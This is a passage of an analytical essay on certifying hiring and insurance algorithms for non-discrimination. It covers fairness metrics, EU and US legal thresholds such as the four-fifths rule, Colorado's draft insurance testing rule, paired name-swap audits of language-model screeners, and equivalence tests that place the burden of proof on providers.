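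But courts have relied heavily on intuition, which fails when the discrimination comes from patterns in data that no applicant can see. Wachter and colleagues therefore want every case about an automated system to start from the same statistical evidence. They propose *conditional demographic disparity*, a stratified measure that looks at who makes up the selected and rejected groups. For people who share a set of attributes *R*, such as having applied for the same job:

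$$A_R = \frac{\text{selected women with } R}{\text{all selected people with } R} \qquad D_R = \frac{\text{rejected women with } R}{\text{all rejected people with } R}$$

Women are at a disadvantage within the stratum if *D<sub>R</sub>* is larger than *A<sub>R</sub>*. In the hiring example, women make up a larger share of all rejected applicants (51.9%) than of those selected (47.9%). This disparity reverses once the comparison takes account of the job. Women make up 39.4% of the rejected logistics applicants and 40.4% of those selected, and in communications they make up 59.6% and 60.7%.

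Wachter and colleagues want their measure to report the size of the disparity and leave courts to choose the legitimate factors and decide how much disparity is too much. Certification has to end in a yes or no, which the measure alone does not provide, so it is an awkward basis for a certificate. A certifier could still adopt it by setting its own limit and stating plainly that the limit is a condition of the certificate, with no bearing on whether a court would find discrimination.

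The AI Act has since strengthened the case for expressing some legal requirements as numbers. In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024) observe that the Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination before anyone has used the system, whereas discrimination law judges individual cases afterwards. Providers can check for such biases only if somebody translates the legal requirements into technical ones. Deck and colleagues reject a single metric for all settings and call for guidance from democratically justified institutions.

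The two bodies of law differ less than this suggests. As Grazioso and colleagues note, indirect discrimination in EU law includes a disadvantage that a practice *would* cause, so an assessor can look for it before any harm has occurred. A statistical disparity can also help a claimant shift the burden of proof to the employer.

Meding (2025) finds in *It's complicated* that Article 10 covers only a system's data and that, apart from the rule on feedback loops, little in the Act directly regulates biased outputs. Ordinary discrimination law therefore still has to cover them. A standard confined to the wording of Article 10 could leave the 4-point gap in selection rates unexamined, so a certificate meant to cover decisions would need its own output measure.

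### Who should choose the measure?

A regulator could prescribe one measure for everyone, so that buyers could compare tools and no provider could choose the measure that makes its product look best. New York City's Local Law 144 takes this approach for hiring tools by requiring audits to report selection rates and impact ratios. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act's lack of specific fairness metrics as a critical gap and proposes a standardised framework. But no single measure suits every use that the Act covers, and providers would tune their systems to the prescribed measure. Ferrara notes that a model can reach equal selection rates while favouring a group on one feature and penalising it on another, so the two biases cancel in the totals but individuals are still treated unequally.

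Letting the provider declare and justify a measure allows the choice to fit the use, and the provider usually knows the system best. But the provider also has the most to gain from a lenient choice. Meding calls the resulting abuse "fairness hacking". Checking only that some measure exists would not help much. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for instance, contains a catalogue for assessors that includes a check that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups. As worded, the check does not specify which metric the provider should have applied.

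A sector standard could instead list the permitted measures for each use. For recruitment it might require selection rates both overall and by job, and for diagnosis equal error rates and calibration. Tools for the same purpose would remain comparable, and hospitals would not have to follow a rule made for employers. There would still be doubts about whether standards bodies should settle such questions and how openly they work. A notice dated 27 November on the European Ombudsman's page *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a new request to the Commission about that openness. A long list would also give providers back the freedom to choose the measure they prefer. For example, a standard that permitted every measure in the existing European technical report on bias would constrain almost no providers.

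The sector list looks like the best of these options if it assigns a measure to each use and requires reasons for departing from it. The provider could still report extra measures, but not in place of the assigned one.

### Which groups, compared with whom?

A certificate that covers only sex provides no evidence about age or disability. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A certificate should name the grounds the assessor tested.

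Testing each attribute separately can miss disparities between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are equal in size, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so tests of sex alone or race alone find no difference. Kearns and colleagues, whose work Grazioso and colleagues discuss, named this problem "fairness gerrymandering". The remedy is to test intersectional groups such as Black women directly, although each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group and makes the estimates less reliable. Meding notes that it is still unsettled whether the EU Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination as a distinct form. A certifier can test for it anyway, because a voluntary certificate can cover more than the law requires.

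Splitting groups can also help a defendant if the test is badly chosen. In some EU judgments, courts have implicitly asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule disadvantages. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that disadvantages all 10 Black employees. Under this test, it would escape suspicion by also disadvantaging just 10 white employees. A company accused of disadvantaging women could similarly divide them by ethnicity until no subgroup formed a majority of those disadvantaged. Comparing each group's share of the people selected with its share of those rejected prevents this, because each additional subgroup adds a comparison that the company could fail.

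The choice of *reference group*, the group against which the assessor compares the others, can also change the result. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 800 white applicants (50%), 63 of 150 Black applicants (42%) and 30 of 50 Asian applicants (60%). The ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 if the reference is the group with the highest rate, 0.84 if it is the largest group, and 0.85 if it is the average for all applicants. Using the highest rate prevents the provider from choosing a convenient comparison, but here it makes the result depend on a rate calculated from only 50 people. A certificate should fix the reference group and its minimum size before the test.

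The certificate should define outcomes with equal care. Grazioso and colleagues warn that audits often reduce several possible outcomes to two. If the hiring tool sorted applicants into "interview", "reserve list" and "reject", most of the men who missed an interview might go on the reserve list while most of the women were rejected. An audit that counted only interviews would not show this difference.

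### The tool or the whole decision process?

The ranking tool may be only one step in the hiring process an applicant goes through, and bias can enter before it. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) describes job platforms where a chatbot interviews candidates and converts their answers into a list of skills. If the chatbot records fewer skills for people who write cautiously or in a second language, even an unbiased ranking tool will rank them lower. Forster and colleagues propose auditing the extraction step separately, for example by swapping gendered expressions in interview transcripts, and holding back profiles with serious errors until someone has corrected them. They report no results from a working platform.

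People can add to the gap after the tool has finished. If recruiters hire 40% of the 500 men the tool selected (200) and 35% of the 460 women (161), the impact ratio falls from 0.92 for the tool to 0.805 for the whole process. Human review does not reliably correct a biased tool. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured certain races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate.

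The provider can test only what it controls, but the deployer writes the advertisement, sets the cut-off score and employs the recruiters. Meding warns that tests by the provider alone may not suit the setting where the system is used. A certificate for the tool should therefore name its version, the cut-off and the type of job tested. An employer that wants to certify its hiring process needs a separate assessment based on its own decisions.

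### Paired tests of hiring tools built on language models

Some hiring tools now use a large language model to judge résumés. Assessors can test such a tool without waiting for real applicants by running a *paired counterfactual test*. They submit two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the tool accepts one and rejects the other, the signal caused the difference, provided the tool gives consistent answers to the same input. The method comes from labour economists' audit studies of real employers.

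*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) measured the gap in acceptance rates between Black-named and white-named candidates for fourteen language models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

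None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, two did so marginally, and four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. A provider could therefore reverse its hiring tool's bias by replacing the language model inside it, so each time the model was replaced, the certificate would have to lapse or the assessor would have to repeat the test.

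The format of the test also matters. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The models shortlisted Black-named and white-named applicants at rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, although an average over five models could conceal a larger gap in one. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, at least about as much as any demographic effect in the study.

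When all four candidates had the same profile under different names, every model ranked them as tied, and when asked afterwards, the models usually labelled the request a test of fairness. They tied candidates who differed only in a hobby just as consistently, so the ties could reflect either caution or the fact that the profiles were otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only when they varied the candidates' quality and balanced names across the profiles. They conclude that clearing a model in one format does not certify it for another. An assessor should use the same format as the hiring tool and shuffle the order of candidates.

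Names are a limited signal of demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which models discriminated based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of résumés revealed demographic identity even after researchers had removed the identifying details. An audit can vary such signals too, but writing two versions that differ only in dialect is harder than changing a name. A version of each résumé without a name is a useful control. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, an effect that a comparison of men with women would have missed.

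Paired tests can miss disparities that selection rates reveal. The tool that penalises career breaks would pass every test that changed only the name, yet it would still select 46% of women and 50% of men. Barach's method can catch some of these cases by resetting all the listed proxies for a protected group at once and scoring the applicant again. It can flag a rejection that would have been an acceptance for a human reviewer to investigate, but it detects only the influence of proxies that the assessor has listed.

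## How large a disparity should a certificate allow?

A certificate needs a *margin*, the largest gap that its issuer accepts. US regulators and courts have set several numerical thresholds for disparity, but nearly all of them mark the point at which someone must look more closely. A certifier needs a threshold at which the assessor can stop looking, and the existing figures may be poorly suited to that purpose.

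### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four US federal bodies adopted them jointly in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Under the *four-fifths rule*, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.80) as evidence of "adverse impact". The hiring tool's ratio is 0.92, and it would still be at least 0.80 if the tool selected 60 fewer women.

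The rule is only a rule of thumb. The same paragraph of the Guidelines lets agencies find adverse impact in smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and disregard larger differences based on small numbers. For example, if a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.60, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. The EEOC also could not have made the rule binding, because Title VII lets it issue rules with the force of law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) notes in its regulatory plan.

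Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 meant that the employer had to *validate* the procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. It was not itself a finding of discrimination. Similarly, in a Title VII case, once the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer can defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

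Software developers adopted the ratio without these later steps. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace its spread through fairness toolkits and the confusion it causes when developers use it in settings where the original legal terms apply. A certifier who used 0.80 as a pass mark would make the same mistake by treating a ratio meant to prompt further inquiry as the final result.

### The rule after the federal changes of 2025 and 2026

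The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers might assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools under existing law. Federal policy has since turned against this approach. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

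*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded on 9 June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It was issued by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office reasoned that the Guidelines contemplate liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is the city of New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office also objects to the burden of validation, for which the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. On the office's reading, selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and disparate impact serves only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

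Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules on 31 July 2026. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects the change to have limited practical effect on private employers. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the Guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC says the rescission would not change how other agencies apply their copies of the Guidelines.

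Title VII still contains the disparate-impact procedure that Congress wrote into it in 1991, private individuals can still sue under it, and the opinion does not bind courts. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies dispute the opinion's reasoning. They argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the bans on unequal treatment and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

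A private certifier can still use the 0.80 threshold, but can no longer count on federal endorsement of it. There is also a new legal risk, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if the employer makes them to alter the racial balance. A provider that adjusted its tool to reach a required ratio for Black applicants would be creating evidence of that purpose.

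### Ratio or gap?

Apart from its legal problems, the four-fifths rule produces odd results when selection rates are very low or very high. Suppose one tool selects 2% of men and 1.5% of women, and another selects 90% of men and 75% of women.

| | 2% and 1.5% | 50% and 46% | 90% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Women selected per 1,000, compared with men | 5 fewer | 40 fewer | 150 fewer |
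| Women's rejection rate ÷ men's | 1.01 | 1.08 | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The first tool fails the four-fifths rule because of a difference of 5 women in 1,000. The second passes, although it rejects two and a half times as many women as men. Which tool looks worse depends on whether the assessor counts selections or rejections.

A limit in percentage points has the opposite weakness. If the rule allowed any gap below five points, a tool that selected 4% of men and no women would pass. The five-point limit equals the four-fifths rule when the highest selection rate is 25%, since a fifth of 25 is 5, and is stricter above that rate and looser below it. A points limit therefore suits insurers, who approve most applicants, better than employers who interview one applicant in fifty.

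The *odds ratio* in the last row shows the same disparity whether the assessor counts selections or rejections. The odds of selection are the number selected divided by the number rejected, so women's odds with the second tool are 75 to 25, or 3, men's are 9, and the ratio is 0.33. Counting rejections inverts the ratio to 3. But few applicants or employers would know what an odds ratio of 0.85 means. A rule with both a minimum impact ratio and a maximum gap is easier to explain, and it would rule out both the tool that excludes women and the one that rejects a quarter of them.

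It would also reject the tool with rates of 2% and 1.5%. A woman applying there has a quarter less chance of being selected than a man, which adds up to many lost interviews in a large applicant pool, so the rejection is less harsh than it may seem. With only 1,000 applicants of each sex, the difference between 20 selected men and 15 selected women could easily be chance, but that is a reason to collect more data before deciding rather than evidence that the limit is wrong.

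### Colorado's draft rule for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance tried to combine statistical significance with a minimum gap in a 2023 draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. The draft applies to life insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or home ownership, or models built on such data. Its procedure for testing decisions to approve or deny an application has five steps.

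1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and address, an inference that introduces errors of its own. The categories are Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander (API) and White.
2. It fits a *logistic regression*, a model of how the chance of approval varies with several factors at once. The permitted *control variables* are policy type, face amount (the sum insured), age, gender and tobacco use.
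3. It checks whether the p-value for any group's difference from White applicants is below 0.05. If none is, testing ends.
4. It converts each significant difference into percentage points. If the gap is under five points, testing ends.
5. It tests the individual variables to find which ones contribute to the gap.

The regression in the second step has this form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approved})}{1-P(\text{approved})}=\beta_0+\beta_H\,\text{Hispanic}+\beta_B\,\text{Black}+\beta_A\,\text{API}+\gamma\cdot\text{controls}$$

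Each group variable is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so the coefficient β<sub>B</sub> compares Black applicants with White applicants who have the same control values. The fourth step converts that coefficient into a difference in approval rates, which is easier to judge.

Without controls, the procedure would end at the third step for the hiring tool, because the p-value is 0.07. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and the same rates, it would end at the fourth step, because the four-point gap is less than five points.

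The premium test has the same structure. The insurer fits a linear regression to the premium per $1,000 of face amount. If the p-value is below 0.05 and the group's premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies, the insurer must test individual variables.

That benchmark is weak. The draft tests significance against White policyholders but measures size against all policyholders, including the group itself. Suppose White policyholders pay $2.00 and hold 60% of the policies, and Black policyholders pay $2.12 and hold the rest. The average is about $2.05, so Black policyholders pay 6% more than White policyholders but only 3.5% more than the average, which is too small a gap to trigger further testing. The draft also does not mention the controls in this step. If they are not applied, a group that is cheap to insure because it is young could pay less than the overall average while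 paying more than White people of the same age.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) objected to the draft's reliance on p-values because they tend to shrink as samples grow, while assessments based on small samples may be unreliable. The five-point condition largely addresses the concern about large samples by screening out trivial differences at large insurers, but the small-sample problem is serious. If an insurer approves 94% of 100 applicants in one group and 86% of 100 in another, the p-value is still above 0.05, so the insurer would have nothing more to do despite the eight-point gap. Small insurers would therefore pass largely because they have few applicants. The problem may extend well beyond them, since the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) questioned whether Colorado produces enough life insurance applications to give significant results at all.

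The American Academy of Actuaries also asked why the draft left health history out of the controls, since an insurer has an obvious reason to consider it. A gap caused by differences in health could therefore send an insurer on to the fifth step, but the models there include every underwriting factor, which limits the harm of the omission.

The fifth step has a worse flaw. The insurer fits two models with all its variables, one with the race and ethnicity estimates and one without. If the coefficient of an outside variable, such as a credit score, differs at all between the two models, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory and requires the insurer to remedy it. But as the actuaries explained, a regression estimates all its coefficients jointly, so adding a variable often changes the coefficients of the others. Even a change from 0.310 to 0.308 would count as unfair discrimination,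 although the fourth step allows a gap of almost five points.

Colorado had still not adopted the testing rule in October 2025. The Colorado Division of Insurance first waived the reporting of test results for 2024. Its *Concerning the Quantitative Testing Reporting Requirement for Life Insurers* (2024), reissued in October 2025, extends the waiver to the reports due that December, but the division expects later reports to describe the tests. The state has widened its separate governance rule to car and health insurers, who must also document their quantitative testing for unfair discrimination, InsureReinsure reports. Insurers can therefore be required to describe their tests even though there is no official threshold to test against.

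### Other numerical schemes

US courts often ask how many standard deviations separate the observed result from the one that equal treatment would produce. The Supreme Court used this approach in two 1977 cases, one on jury selection and one on teacher hiring, and suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. The hiring tool's gap is 1.79 standard deviations. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap is about 0.9 standard deviations for the tool with rates of 2% and 1.5%, and 8.8 for the one with rates of 90% and 75%, so both results are the opposite of those under the four-fifths rule.

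Two standard deviations correspond roughly to a p-value of 0.05, so the convention measures the strength of the evidence and gives little information about the size of the disparity. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether to consider size as well. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 count in which six circuits endorsed considering practical significance in employment cases, three opposed it, and three had no clear precedent.

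Analysts of lending often compare outcomes such as interest rates using the *standardised mean difference*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individual borrowers. If Black borrowers pay 8.3% on average, white borrowers pay 8.0% and the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, the result is 0.2. Unlike the courts' measure, it does not grow with the sample size. US lending law sets no limit for it. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, but that label was meant for comparing research findings, not for deciding how large an overcharge is acceptable.

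New York's Department of Financial Services lets insurers decide how large a difference counts as disproportionate. Its July 2024 circular letter lists several measures, including impact ratios, odds ratios for denials and standardised mean differences, but sets no threshold. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect must look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. The Indian fairness standard similarly leaves the thresholds to the assessor.

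| Scheme | What the assessor compares | Where the line falls | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, US hiring | Ratio of selection rates | Below 0.80 | Employer has to justify the procedure |
| Two-standard-deviation convention, US courts | Gap ÷ its standard error | Above about 2 or 3 | Court doubts that chance explains the gap |
| Colorado draft, approvals | Approval rates after controls | p below 0.05 and a gap of 5 points or more | Insurer tests individual variables |
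| Colorado draft, premiums | Premium per $1,000 of face amount | p below 0.05 and 5% or more above the average | Insurer tests individual variables |
| Standardised mean difference, lending | Difference in averages ÷ spread among borrowers | No legal limit | Lender or regulator decides |
| New York insurance guidance | Several measures | No fixed line | Insurer explains the effect and seeks alternatives |
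| Indian fairness standard | Results of several fairness measures | Assessor sets it for the sector | Software calculates an overall score |

None of these schemes provides a ready-made margin. The US numbers trigger further steps, and the New York and Indian schemes let the insurer or the assessor choose the number.

### Could the provider do better?

A fixed threshold does not depend on whether the provider could have avoided the disparity. A gap of four points may be the best anyone can achieve with the available data, or it may result from carelessness. Auerbach and colleagues offer a way to find out whether an algorithm is *improvable*, meaning that another permissible algorithm would be more accurate for both groups and have a smaller disparity between them.

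Write *A* for accuracy within a group, *F* for the outcome on which the groups are compared, 0 for the existing algorithm and 1 for a candidate replacement. The candidate is an improvement if

$$\frac{A_1}{A_0}>1+\Delta_A \ \text{ in each group} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|F_1^{\text{Black}}-F_1^{\text{White}}|}{|F_0^{\text{Black}}-F_0^{\text{White}}|}<1-\Delta_F$$

The analyst chooses the two Δ values, which set how large the improvements must be. If both are zero, any improvement counts, but if Δ<sub>F</sub> is 0.5, the candidate must cut the disparity by more than half.

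Searching for a better algorithm and judging it on the same data would be misleading, because some candidates look good only by luck. The analyst therefore splits the data at random, builds a candidate on one part, and tests it against the existing algorithm on the other. The null hypothesis is that the existing algorithm cannot be improved in the specified way. The candidate has to pass three tests, one for accuracy in each of the two groups and one for the disparity. The p-value for the split is the largest of the three p-values.

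The result of a single data split depends partly on chance, and an analyst who wants a particular result can keep splitting until it appears. Auerbach and colleagues repeat the procedure and take the median p-value, rejecting at the 5% level only if it is below 0.025. They prove that with enough repetitions, this is harder to manipulate than a single split. Seven repetitions would be enough if the p-values were independent.

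Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large US hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3%. They measured accuracy by how sick the enrolled patients were, counting each patient's active chronic illnesses in the following year. They measured unfairness by the difference in that count between enrolled Black and White patients.

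Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients averaged about 6.5 chronic illnesses and enrolled White patients about 5.1, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. Under the replacement, a standard machine-learning model trained to predict illness, the averages were about 7.6 and 7.4. Enrolled patients in both groups were sicker than before, and the difference fell from 1.4 illnesses to about 0.25. The median p-value was 0.0001. The data supported reducing the disparity by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

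The test's result depends on how accuracy is measured. The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, and when Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the expected costs of the enrolled patients, they could not show that the algorithm was improvable. A hospital that claimed to be looking for expensive patients could have defended using it. An assessor therefore has to decide what the system is for before running the test, just as a court has to decide what the business legitimately needs.

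A negative result is harder to interpret. It may mean that no better algorithm exists, that there is too little data, or that the analyst searched badly. A provider could also define the permissible algorithms so narrowly that none beats its own. The test needs outcomes for the people the algorithm turned down, which the hospital had but employers usually lack.

The test cannot replace a margin, because an algorithm with a 30-point gap would count as unimprovable if no permissible alternative did better. But it gives a certifier a reason to refuse a tool whose gap is within the margin but plainly avoidable. It may also matter more in US courts if they adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, under which claimants must prove that an equally effective alternative exists, taking its cost into account. Claimants would also have to account for the cost of switching, which accuracy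 doesn't measure.

### Who should set the margin?

A provider that sets its own margin can measure its gap first and then declare a slightly larger one acceptable. An assessor is a better choice only if providers cannot shop around for the most generous margin. This leaves public authorities, which are at least answerable for the choice. The main argument against letting them set the margin is that an official number becomes a target. The Office of Legal Counsel fears that employers will meet such targets by favouring people of particular races, and providers might also stop improving once they reach the number.

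Colorado proposed precise thresholds but had not adopted them two years later, while New York's guidance, which sets none, is in force. Colorado has not attributed the delay to the thresholds, but they gave critics specific numbers to attack. New York's insurers, however, still have to decide for themselves how large a disparity is acceptable. A regulator could reduce these problems by starting with one use for which it can collect data on the disparities that existing tools produce, such as the first screening of job applications.

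The best reason to vary the margin between uses is the harm to each person. A woman who misses an interview because of a four-point gap can apply elsewhere, but a defendant wrongly held in jail cannot recover the time. A regulator should allow a smaller disparity where decisions are grave or hard to reverse. It should also consider how many stages the process has. If three stages each had the hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.92, each would pass on its own, but their combined ratio would be 0.78, below the four-fifths line.

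It is less clear that the margin should depend on the number of people affected. With the same four-point gap, a woman who applies to a small employer is at the same disadvantage as one who applies to a large employer, and has the same claim to fair treatment. The gap does deny interviews to more women in a large system, 40,000 if a million women apply compared with 40 if 1,000 do, which seems to call for a tighter limit. But scale is a better reason to demand more evidence and a more thorough search for alternatives, since a large provider can spread the cost over more decisions.

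Market share is different because it affects the individual applicant. Suppose each applicant applies to five employers. If the employers decide independently, each selecting 50% of men and 46% of women as the hiring tool does, 96.9% of men and 95.4% of women get at least one interview, a gap of 1.5 points. If all five use the same tool and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, only 50% of men and 46% of women get an interview, a gap of 4 points. A tool that dominates its market should have a tighter margin because applicants it wrongly rejects have fewer chances to be selected elsewhere.

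If human recruiters produced a gap of 12 points and a tool would reduce it to 6, refusing the tool under a five-point margin could leave women worse off. But a margin set relative to past practice would allow the largest gaps to employers with the worst records, and providers would have a reason to choose a baseline with a large gap. In the demonstration of the Indian software, the supposedly fair reference had the larger gap, which shows how easily a baseline can mislead. It would be better to keep the margin fixed and publish the comparison with the old process beside the verdict. Where the law allows, an employer could then adopt the better tool without a certificate and explain why.

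For the first sift of job applications, a regulator might reasonably start with a maximum gap of five points and a minimum impact ratio of 0.80. The hiring tool's measured rates satisfy both. Choosing these figures is a political judgement, but the regulator can revise them as evidence accumulates. If improvability tests on many hiring tools showed that providers could reach a gap of two points without losing accuracy, a five-point limit would be hard to justify.

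## Which hypothesis test should decide, and who bears the burden of proof?

The hiring tool's measured gap of 4 points is within a 5-point margin, but the margin applies to the true gap, which may be larger. A hypothesis test accounts for this uncertainty, and its result depends on what the assessor presumes while the data are unclear. Many published fairness tests start from a presumption of fairness, under which a provider with very little data gets a certificate. Certification should start from a presumption of non-compliance, so that the provider has to bring evidence first.

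### What the test presumes

Let Δ be the true gap in selection rates and δ the margin. A *violation test* presumes that the tool complies and looks for evidence that it does not:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \le \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| > \delta$$

An *equivalence test* presumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

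H<sub>0</sub> is the null hypothesis and H<sub>1</sub> the alternative. If the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis, the presumption stands.

The tests also limit different mistakes, because a significance level caps only the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. At the 5% level, a violation test fails a compliant tool at most 5% of the time, but the level does not limit how often the test passes a non-compliant one. An equivalence test passes a non-compliant tool at most 5% of the time, but it may fail many compliant ones.

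Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and the margin is five percentage points. A violation test finds that women's disadvantage exceeds the margin if the tool selects 413 or fewer of 1,000 women. An equivalence test certifies the tool if 487 to 513 women are selected. If the number is from 414 to 486, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the presumption decides the case. The hiring tool, which selects 460 women, is in that range.

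Many fairness tests are violation tests with a margin of zero. For example, *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) uses "the classifier is fair" as its null hypothesis, where fair means exactly equal error rates.

### Who has a reason to supply evidence

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. Whoever wants to overturn a presumption has to produce the evidence, so the choice of null hypothesis determines whether the auditor or the provider bears the burden of proof.

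The burden of proof also affects how much data the provider will disclose. Under a presumption of compliance, the provider passes unless the auditor can prove a violation, so its safest course is to disclose as little as the law allows. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 42% for women. A test for any difference would detect the gap about 95% of the time with 1,000 applicants of each sex, but only about 21% of the time with 100 of each. A provider that supplied the smaller file would therefore pass about four times out of five. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the same provider would want to supply every record it had.

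Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which they read as asking for "statistically significant" bias audits without specifying a null hypothesis. The phrase is also a problem because a significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, never confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and this is true, an auditor told to collect data until the result is significant would either never finish or raise a false alarm.

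Cen and Alur presume compliance in their worked procedure, but they do not recommend any one presumption for every setting. The choice should depend on the consequences of the verdict. Raghavan and Kim (2026) explain in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that US courts use statistical tests retrospectively, to decide whether a challenged practice deserves further scrutiny. It makes sense there for the claimant to show a disparity first, and a regulator that wants to fine a company should likewise have to prove a violation.

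A certificate is a positive claim that a system is fair, made to people who cannot check it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) argues that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system under test. The firm can often produce more evidence by running its software on more cases, while an applicant has only one decision to show.

### How an equivalence test works

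The equivalence test comes from medicine, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug acts almost exactly like the original. A small trial that finds no difference doesn't show this, because it may have missed one. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann proposed running *two one-sided tests*, one for each direction in which the products could differ. *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing* (Lo, Datta and Salami, 2024) draws on this literature for AI, and Huang and Hooker apply the same method to insurance prices.

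After fixing the margin and the significance level, the assessor computes the measured gap *d* and its *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured gap and the true one:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}+\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}}$$

Here *p* is a group's selection rate and *n* its size. For the hiring tool, the standard error is 2.23 points. The assessor then measures how far the gap is from each end of the permitted range, in standard errors:

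$$z_{\text{upper}}=\frac{\delta-d}{SE} \qquad\qquad z_{\text{lower}}=\frac{\delta+d}{SE}$$

At the 5% level, the hiring tool passes only if both test statistics exceed 1.645. The lower test gives 4.03, which rules out a lead of five points or more for women. The upper test gives only 0.45, so men could well be five points or more ahead, and the assessor refuses the certificate.

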